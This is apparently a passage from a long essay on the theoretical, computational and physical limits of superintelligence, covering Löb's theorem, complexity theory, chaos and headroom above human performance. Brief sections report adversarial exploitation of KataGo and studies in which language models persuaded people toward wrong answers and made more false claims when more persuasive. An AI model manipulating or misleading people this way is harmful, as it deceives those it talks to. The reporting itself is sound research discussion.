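*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a general version of the lamp result. Its *inference devices* include anything that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a computer that predicts, an instrument that observes or a record of the past. Each device is part of the universe it answers questions about, and each has a question it cannot reliably answer.

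Wolpert's example uses the clockwork universe of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who claimed that a mind with complete knowledge of the present could predict the whole future. We could list every state of this universe in which a certain computer displays "yes" at noon, then make a second list of what those states will have become by one o'clock. If we then ask the computer to display at noon whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state that is *not* on the second list, its answer will be wrong. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in a state on the list, and if it displays "no", it won't be. This is true even if someone loaded the correct answer into the computer beforehand.

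Wolpert also proved that no two devices can reliably predict each other if people can choose each one's setting regardless of the other's. Suppose device A is set to answer "Is B's answer yes?" and device B is set to answer "Is A's answer no?" For both to be right, their answers would have to be the same and also opposite, which is impossible. So two independent superintelligences could not both be infallible about each other. The proof doesn't rule out a superintelligence predicting a person who can't predict it. Wolpert remarks that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any one question there could be a device that answers it.

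AIXI has a more basic difficulty predicting itself, because the computable worlds it considers cannot include AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but doesn't think the game is running their brain.

An obvious repair is to make the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in a world where each observation simply copies the agent's last action. For some series of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a series itself. A standard adjustment to the probabilities prevents this failure in worlds without randomness.

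Two agents that predict each other face another difficulty. For A to predict B, A's hypotheses must include B's strategy, but that strategy depends on B's hypotheses about A. If A adds B's strategy to its hypotheses, A's own strategy may change, and then B's may change in response. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* breaks this loop with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that can answer questions no program can. Suppose a machine uses the oracle to check whether its own chance of printing 1 is above a half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers at random, the machine prints 1 half the time, which contradicts neither answer. Like the forecast of 8,000 cars, a probability of a half is consistent with its own effects, but no one can tell from it what the machine will print.

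With such an oracle, the agents can treat themselves as part of the world and use their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose to cooperate with or betray the other. Each would gain by betraying, whatever the other did, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that knows it faces a copy can expect the copy to choose as it does, and so has a reason to cooperate, though philosophers disagree about whether that reason is a good one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such agents are mathematically consistent, but they are incomputable, so nobody could build them. They must also all use the same oracle, which in effect gives them predictions that have already been made to fit together.

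### Why a reasoner cannot prove itself sound

A reasoner that can't predict everything may still want to prove that its own reasoning is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. It can therefore prove that a proof of S would be trustworthy only when it can already prove S.

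The argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "If this sentence has a proof, then S is true". Gödel's methods make it possible to write L in the language of arithmetic. Suppose the system has proved that if S has a proof, then S is true. The system can then carry out the following proof.

1. If L has a proof, then there is also a proof that L has one.
2. Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
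3. So if L has a proof, S has one too, and by the starting assumption S is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L asserts, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, step 3 gives S.

Now let S be "0 = 1". A system that proved its own soundness would prove that if "0 = 1" has a proof, then 0 equals 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 equals 1. So only an inconsistent system can prove its own soundness.

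This could matter to an AI that designs its successor. Suppose the AI acts only on what it can prove, and the successor is faster but uses the same axioms. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof that any plan the successor proves safe is in fact safe. The AI could check each of the successor's proofs itself, but that would waste much of the extra speed. It could also give the successor weaker axioms that the AI can prove sound, but then each generation would have to reason with weaker axioms than the last.

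The AI could avoid the problem by not insisting on proof. A system's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is sound. People trust arithmetic partly because centuries of use have turned up no contradiction. A superintelligence could trust its reasoning for similar reasons and accept a small chance of being wrong, as Popper thought everyone must.

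### Do the theorems favour human minds?

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. For any consistent machine that proves theorems about arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement that amounts to "this machine cannot prove this statement". The machine can't prove it, so the statement is true. People can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, so Lucas concluded that they can do something the machine can't.

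Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960. The person has shown only that *if* the machine is consistent, the statement is true. The machine can prove that too. To drop the "if", the person would have to know that the machine is consistent. It may be reasonable to believe that a few simple axioms are consistent, but a program that could do everything a human mathematician does would probably be far too complicated for anyone to check. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction.

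People have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Penrose also proposed that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a reason why the link between physics and computation is open to some dispute. Even if Penrose is right, engineers might one day build machines that use the same physics, so his proposal would count only against superintelligence on ordinary computers.

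### How far people are from the limits

The theorems rule out omniscience. A computable mind that knew every truth of arithmetic could solve the halting problem, which no computable process can do, and no mind could infallibly answer every question about a universe that contains it. But a superintelligence only has to far exceed people, who have not overcome these limits either. Genewein and colleagues list Gödel's theorem and the halting problem among the limits on superintelligence, but point out that it is hard to tell from such limits whether one could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

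Small Turing machines give some idea of how far a reasoner could go beyond what people have proved before reaching the limits of logic. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which machines with two symbols and five internal states eventually stop when they start on a blank tape. The slowest one to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. Logicians have also designed a machine with 745 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contain a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove that this machine runs for ever, so the smallest machine they can't settle has between 6 and 745 states. There are more than 3,000 times as many machines with six states as with five, and a superintelligence might settle nearly all the six-state machines without contradicting Turing's or Gödel's theorems.

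Putnam's recipe also shows that no computable predictor is the best one. For any predictor, it gives a sequence that defeats it. A second program can forecast that sequence for as long as the digits match it, and copy the first predictor as soon as they don't. This program can learn everything the first could, plus the sequence that defeated it. If a human brain is a computable predictor, the same construction improves on it, and then on the improved version, without end. One extra sequence is a trivial gain, but much larger gains are possible. Legg proved that for every n, some predictor of little more than n bits can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, if it has enough time to run.

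## What do computing cost and physics put out of reach?

Legg's predictors can learn very complex patterns, but only with unlimited time. Real reasoners don't have that, and a program would need longer than the age of the universe to answer many questions that it could answer in principle. Physics also limits how far ahead anyone can forecast and how much computing is possible with a given amount of energy, matter and space.

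### Problems that double with every switch

In the problem *3-SAT*, the task is to determine whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule requires at least one of up to three conditions, for example that switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on. Checking one setting of the whole row is quick, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A row of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ settings, and a computer that checked a billion billion a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. With 110 switches it would need 41 million years, and with 120 it would need 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

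Computer scientists call a problem easy, or in the class *P*, if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a method takes n³ steps, raising n from 100 to 110 adds about a third to the work. The class *NP* contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with the switches. Another example, from Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022), is finding a path through a network that visits every point exactly once. A fast method for either problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

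Even if they are right, this concerns the hardest cases. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve problems like 3-SAT with millions of switches, because real designs have structure that a program can exploit. A nearly perfect answer may also be quick to find when a perfect one is not. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is as hard as 3-SAT, but a fast method from 1976 always finds a trip at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

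Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Working through them at a billion billion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so perfect chess is out of reach this way, though excellent chess is not. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) compares the moves that the chess program Stockfish chose in 100 mid-game positions with those it chose after searching 17 billion positions, which took about four hours. A search of about 8 million positions did as well as a search of a billion, which the paper presents as evidence that extra computing soon stops helping. But because the standard was Stockfish's own longer search, the test could not reveal mistakes that Stockfish makes however deeply it searches. AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish decisively.

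Good approximations are not always available. If each rule forbids one of the eight possible settings of three switches, setting the switches by coin toss obeys seven eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee any larger fixed share, even when some setting obeys every rule. An approximation can also be useless, as when an encryption key with one wrong digit fails to decrypt the message.

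### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It implies that in the worst cases of 3-SAT, any method must do as much work as trying every setting of some fixed fraction of the switches. If the fraction were 1 per cent, 10,000 switches would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps and 20,000 would take about 2²⁰⁰. Hundreds of studies relied on ETH, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

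In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In both new algorithms, the fraction keeps shrinking as the number of switches grows. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a check in Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. It adds that the result does not settle whether P equals NP, because the running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of switches.

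In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches and two rules. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires at least one of switches 2 and 3 to be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules shared no switch, the total would be the number of settings that obey the first rule times the number that obey the second. So the method gradually changes the second rule, replacing its switch 2 with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the rules share no switch and the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

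For other values of T, the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line. Someone who knows that the line's height at T = 1 is 3 and its slope is −2 can follow it back to T = 0 and get 5, the right count for the original puzzle. With many switches, the line becomes a complicated curve, and working out its slopes takes much of the effort.

Neither algorithm has any practical use. For puzzles with a few rules per switch, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could write down a puzzle that large. Majdoddin (2026) improved the other algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but found that for puzzles with as many rules as switches, it would still overtake the best existing methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ rules, while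 the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. By his calculation, no algorithm with the same general plan could help with ordinary 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend replacing ETH with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It allows the exponent to grow a little more slowly than the number of switches, n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other power of n below 1. The new algorithms divide the exponent by roughly the square root of the logarithm of n, which is too small a reduction to violate the hypothesis. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also states that they don't reduce the exponent by a factor of a fixed power of n.

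Most of the results that relied on ETH therefore still hold in a slightly weaker form. For finding the shortest trip through n points on a flat map, ETH ruled out methods whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent of n^0.49. For a million points, those exponents are 1,000 and about 870, so the worst cases still look hopeless.

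Some problems did become easier in theory, such as finding the largest group of people in which no two know each other. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the gain doesn't clearly extend to problems where the chosen group must form a connected network. The natural way to turn such a problem into 3-SAT uses about n log n switches, and the extra switches cancel the saving.

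Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody except him and his friends would notice immediate consequences. The episode still matters to arguments about superintelligence. ETH was unproven, and although Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years, people believed it largely because decades of human effort had produced nothing that contradicted it. That was weaker evidence about what a better searcher could find than about what humans could find. The Satisfiability Hypothesis and P ≠ NP rest on similar evidence.

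Cryptography gives more practical reasons for caution. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly reported in December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this encryption. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their systems to new standards by mid-2027. Anyone who says that a superintelligence could not break a certain code should therefore specify which code, and how extensively machines have already been used to try to break it.

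### Chaos and the two-week forecast

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they reach a certain size. If we measure today's weather a thousand times more accurately, the error needs about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000) to reach that size, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. A millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days.

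*Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives the example of squaring a number, subtracting 1.9, and repeating this with the result once a second. Starting from 0.5 gives −1.65, then 0.8225, and the values never settle down. When the starting number was off by one ten-billionth, a forecast stayed accurate for 49 seconds. Making that error a million times smaller extended this to 74 seconds.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. They say Laplace's all-predicting mind would need to know the present exactly, but quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty about every atom, and chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things people can see. They report that after about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than predictions based on past averages for the same place.

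The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the doubling calculation suggests, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Suppose measuring eddies half as large extends the forecast by a day, halving the size again adds half a day, the next halving adds a quarter, and so on. The total gain would never exceed two days, however fine the measurements. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites two studies from 2019 as evidence that local forecasts will never extend beyond 15 or 16 days.

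Machine learning has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on decades of past weather, and adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts in 2020 until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

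However, Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same adjustments improved the forecasts of a different model, Pangu-Weather, much less than GraphCast's, which suggests that they partly made up for faults in GraphCast. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that there is no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted. A model with this flaw is poor evidence about how chaotic the weather is. The two-week limit is perhaps less certain than it was, but a superintelligence would still need far better measurements to get past it.

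### Getting results without a forecast

People can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict the details. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2040, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that the statistics sometimes drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

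People can also control some systems that they can't predict far ahead. In the calculator example, the rule leaves one number, about −0.966, unchanged. Near this number, any deviation almost doubles each second, so someone who can measure only to within a thousandth can't forecast much more than ten seconds ahead. But if they can also nudge the number back by the measured deviation every second, they can keep it close to −0.966 indefinitely. Each nudge leaves an error of at most 0.001, which grows only to about 0.002 before the next one. Balancing a broom on one hand works in much the same way. Nobody steers hurricanes like this because the method needs quick feedback and a strong enough push.

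Heninger and Johnson cite evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically, though each can also behave regularly. Nobody yet knows whether chaos dominates the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, and that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone precisely over a long period.

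Chaos may protect people from a manipulator who has to plan every word in advance, but it protects them much less from one who can watch how they react. A salesman doesn't need to know what a customer will say in an hour, because he can listen and adjust. Someone who sends a fraudulent email to a million people doesn't need to know who will believe it either. If one in 10,000 does, it will fool 100 people.

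Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to emulate a whole brain on an ordinary computer. An emulation needs a simplified model of each neuron. If neurons amplify small disturbances, the programmer may have to simulate their proteins, and if the proteins amplify them too, the atoms in those proteins. This is a serious problem if the emulation has to do exactly what the original person would have done, but less so if it only has to think as that person might, since a slight disturbance would also have changed how the person acted. Even then, a simplified model has to get the range of likely behaviour right, and nobody knows how much detail that takes.

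### Energy, matter and the speed of light

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

That allows a lot of computing, but exponential problems soon exceed it. If trying each setting in the switch puzzle erased just one bit, searching all the settings of 100 switches would use at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours, a few months' electricity for a household. With 200 switches, the search would take the entire output of the Sun for about 380,000 years. A computer that never erased anything could avoid Landauer's limit in principle, but nobody has built a practical one.

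In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on processing speed that depends on mass. According to quantum mechanics, a system with more energy can change state faster, and mass is a form of energy. Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Even at that rate per kilogram, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the planet's 4.5-billion-year history, could not have tried every setting of 310 on-off switches. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of steps, which would raise the number of switches to about 620. Jacob Bekenstein later found a limit on how much information an object can store, which depends on its size and energy.

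The table compares these limits with a human brain of 1.4 kilograms that uses 20 watts, and with a large modern data centre, assumed to draw one gigawatt, contain 20,000 tonnes of equipment and measure a kilometre across. The brain's speed is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match it, but thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

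| | Brain | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second now | About 10¹⁵ | About 10²¹ |
| Landauer: bits erased a second at 300 K | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Bremermann: bits processed a second | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Bekenstein: bits stored | 2 × 10⁴² | 3 × 10⁵³ |

On these figures, the data centre does as many operations as a million brains but uses as much power as 50 million brains. Bremermann's and Bekenstein's limits are so high that they hardly constrain any machine an engineer might plan. A computer running at Bremermann's limit would have to turn all its matter into energy and would be hotter than the centre of the Sun.

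Landauer's limit is much closer. A modern chip uses about 10⁻¹² joules for a simple operation, roughly 350 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But a single operation may erase a thousand bits or more, so efficiency could improve by only a factor of a few hundred thousand. Genewein and colleagues report that computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. If energy efficiency improved at the same rate, ordinary chips would reach Landauer's limit in about 30 to 50 years.

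The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, and in that time light travels 300 kilometres. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. But if it thought a million times faster than a person, it would have to fit into 30 centimetres to keep signal delays as short relative to its speed of thought. If it used as much energy per operation as the brain, it would also give off 20 megawatts of heat, as much as 10,000 electric kettles.

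Designers could give up some speed, or divide the work among parts that rarely need to communicate. Data centres already have to do this, because light takes about three microseconds to cross a kilometre, and a modern chip does three billion operations in that time. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between chips and memory can take longer than the calculations.

They expect physical limits to bind any superintelligence, and do not take for granted that one could rearrange matter at will with tiny robots or surround a star with solar collectors. But general limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. For example, Landauer's limit gives the least energy needed to erase a bit, but we can't tell whether it rules out finding a cure for ageing without knowing how many bits must be erased in the process.

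## How much room is there above the best human performance?

The physical limits on computing are far enough above the human brain to allow a much more capable mind. But extra ability helps only on tasks where human performance can be improved. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible, and it varies widely between tasks. A person takes several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers and may make a mistake, while a calculator gets the answer at once. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful ten-year-old can already play it perfectly.

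Heninger and Johnson describe two reasons a task may leave little room to outperform the best humans. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so uncertain that nobody can do it well. A superintelligence guessing the tosses of a fair coin would be right half the time, the same as any person.

We can't tell from a low human score how much improvement is possible. If the best doctors correctly diagnose 60 out of 100 patients with puzzling symptoms, the highest possible score might be 61 or 100.

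### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasting is a good place to start because the effect of uncertainty on accuracy is easy to calculate. Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent.

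| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off could therefore improve their expected score by only 0.01.

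A lead that small is hard to detect because the better forecaster scores worse whenever the event doesn't happen. It would take about 340 independent events of this kind for the expected lead to be twice its typical chance variation. American presidential elections alone would take more than 1,300 years to provide that many events.

Yet a small lead can be worth a lot. Suppose a betting market sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and someone knows that the true chance is 70 per cent. If they bet a quarter of their current money on each of 100 such events, one after another, and the market keeps offering the same price, they will typically end up with more than eight times what they started with.

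The "true chance" also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose events of a certain type happen 70 per cent of the time, and nobody can tell them apart. Then a researcher notices a sign that divides them into two equal groups, one with a 95 per cent chance and the other with a 45 per cent chance. The best expected score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. The original limit was partly due to what people had failed to notice, and there may be more such signs to find.

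### Arguments that little room is left

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in turning experience into skill at new tasks. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet rejects the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where the gains shrink as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He thinks people are already quite close to the bound. Machines will have more speed and memory, but he says people can mostly get those from tools.

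Some problems have a bound on how efficiently they can be solved. For example, no plan can guarantee finding one resistance gene among 1,024 candidates with fewer than ten yes-or-no results. A biologist who does it with twelve has 83 per cent of the best possible efficiency, and an infinitely intelligent one would save only two experiments.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that human limitations matter as much as they do in chess for relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

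Their comparison with people who use tools is fair, since professionals do. But both this comparison and the DeepMind definition of ASI need a limit on which tools are allowed. Otherwise the team could use the AI itself, and the AI's results would count as the team's.

### Why the bound may not hold people's rivals back

Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples, but only on the kinds of problem that shaped human brains, such as keeping track of several other people or planning the steps in making a tool. Such problems break up into small parts. He argues that people do much worse when hundreds of parts all affect each other, because they can consider only a few parts at a time. In Halford's experiments with graphs, people had this limit even with all the data in front of them.

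Towell's best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. Each part of the chain can affect distant parts. Researchers had worked on the problem for about fifty years with the help of computers. In a 2020 test on proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. So there had been a lot of room for improvement, and in this case people knew roughly where the upper limit was.

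But AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000 known protein structures, which is a great deal of experience. Under Drexler's distinction between learning and competence, it is evidence of room above the best human performance in competence. Chollet's claim is about learning, so AlphaFold doesn't contradict it.

Towell also thinks the no-free-lunch theorems guarantee that humans are poor at solving problems our ancestors never faced, but those theorems apply only if all possible problems are equally likely.

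Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the existence of limits on prediction does not imply that people are close to them. Heninger and Johnson, who stress those limits more than most, also find it a bit suspicious to assume that human intelligence is near the maximum.

Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, and others in which they don't, such as stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. Shanteau attributes the difference mostly to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether it rained. A parole officer may wait years for a result, and never learns how the prisoners who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. The experts' poor performance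 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that share prices and human behaviour are too uncertain for anyone to predict well.

If poor feedback is what limits people in these professions, there could be plenty of room to improve on the best human performance. A machine would have the same trouble getting feedback, but it could learn from every parole decision in the country, while an officer sees only a few hundred.

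### Draughts, chess and Go

Draughts is one of the few serious games for which the result of perfect play by both sides is known. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it is a draw. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years, so even a perfect opponent could not have expected to do much better than draw with him.

People are much further from the ceiling in chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600 on computer-chess enthusiasts' lists. Nobody has properly calibrated the two scales against each other, but if they match, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against them.

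Nobody has solved chess, so the best possible result from the opening position is unknown. The top programs mostly draw with each other from ordinary starting positions, which suggests that there is little left to gain in results. However, programmers have worked out the right move in every position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions, the winning side can force a checkmate that no human player would find. It takes 549 moves, if both players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

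A player can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect. In Go, AlphaGo Zero won all hundred of its games against the program that beat Lee Sedol, so there is clearly room above the best human play. But even very strong programs can have serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for them in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found a way of surrounding KataGo's stones that KataGo failed to detect, and won more than 97 per cent of their games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

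### Elections and arguments

ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released far stronger models since then, so that gap is out of date.

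Those scores also limit how much better a forecaster could do. Always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25, and knowing every outcome in advance would earn 0. The superforecasters had therefore covered about two thirds of the distance from 0.25 to 0. The remaining third comes from both their mistakes and uncertainty that no one could remove, and nobody knows how much comes from each. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that a perfect forecaster would have only a modest lead over a good team on questions like these, but the present data are not enough to tell.

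The evidence fits their prediction about persuasion less well. In a study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), people took a quiz while either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, and the quiz-takers earned one for correct answers. Quiz-takers went along with the model about 68 per cent of the time and with the human persuaders about 60 per cent of the time. The model was also more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, and believing it then cost quiz-takers money.

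However, the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were members of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about trained people and acts that go seriously against someone's interests. Getting a stranger to miss a quiz question takes far less persuasion than getting them to hand over their savings, which some human fraudsters manage to do.

There is no known ceiling for persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive on political issues. Before that training, the model was evidently much less persuasive than it could be. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims, so there may be less room to improve honest persuasion.

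### Mathematics

Some of the clearest evidence that there is room above the best human performance comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the earlier record rate of four in a year. These earlier figures cover the entire profession, which is a more demanding standard than any one mathematician.

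The largest batch of AI-produced mathematical results came from OpenAI in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 100 to 1,000 dollars.

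Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, so machines did not manage this just by searching quickly for counterexamples, which would be a narrow kind of superiority. Among the 300 problems that papers mention most, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

For the question behind the Riemann hypothesis, we can measure how much room there was above the best human result and where that room ends. The question is how far the usual estimate of the number of primes below x can be from the truth. Before October, no one had proved that the error stays below a power of x with any fixed exponent less than 1. OpenAI's model proved that the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude reduced this to roughly x^(1/2). For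 x = 10²⁴, those limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹², leaving out some smaller factors. Even a superintelligence could not lower the exponent below 1/2, because mathematicians have known for over a century that the error is sometimes that large.

Mathematics as a whole has no ceiling, because there are unlimited questions and no program can answer them all. For example, one of the October papers proves that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

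We would learn more about the model's limits from the 3,600 or so problems it did not resolve, but OpenAI has not released data on which ones they were, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Hindustan Times also reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies were closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. If the signatories are right that mathematicians care mainly about understanding, counting solved problems measures only part of mathematicians' work, and nobody has a score for the rest.

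### New games and ordinary office work

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing Chollet's idea of learning efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026. Each environment is a small game without instructions, and the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

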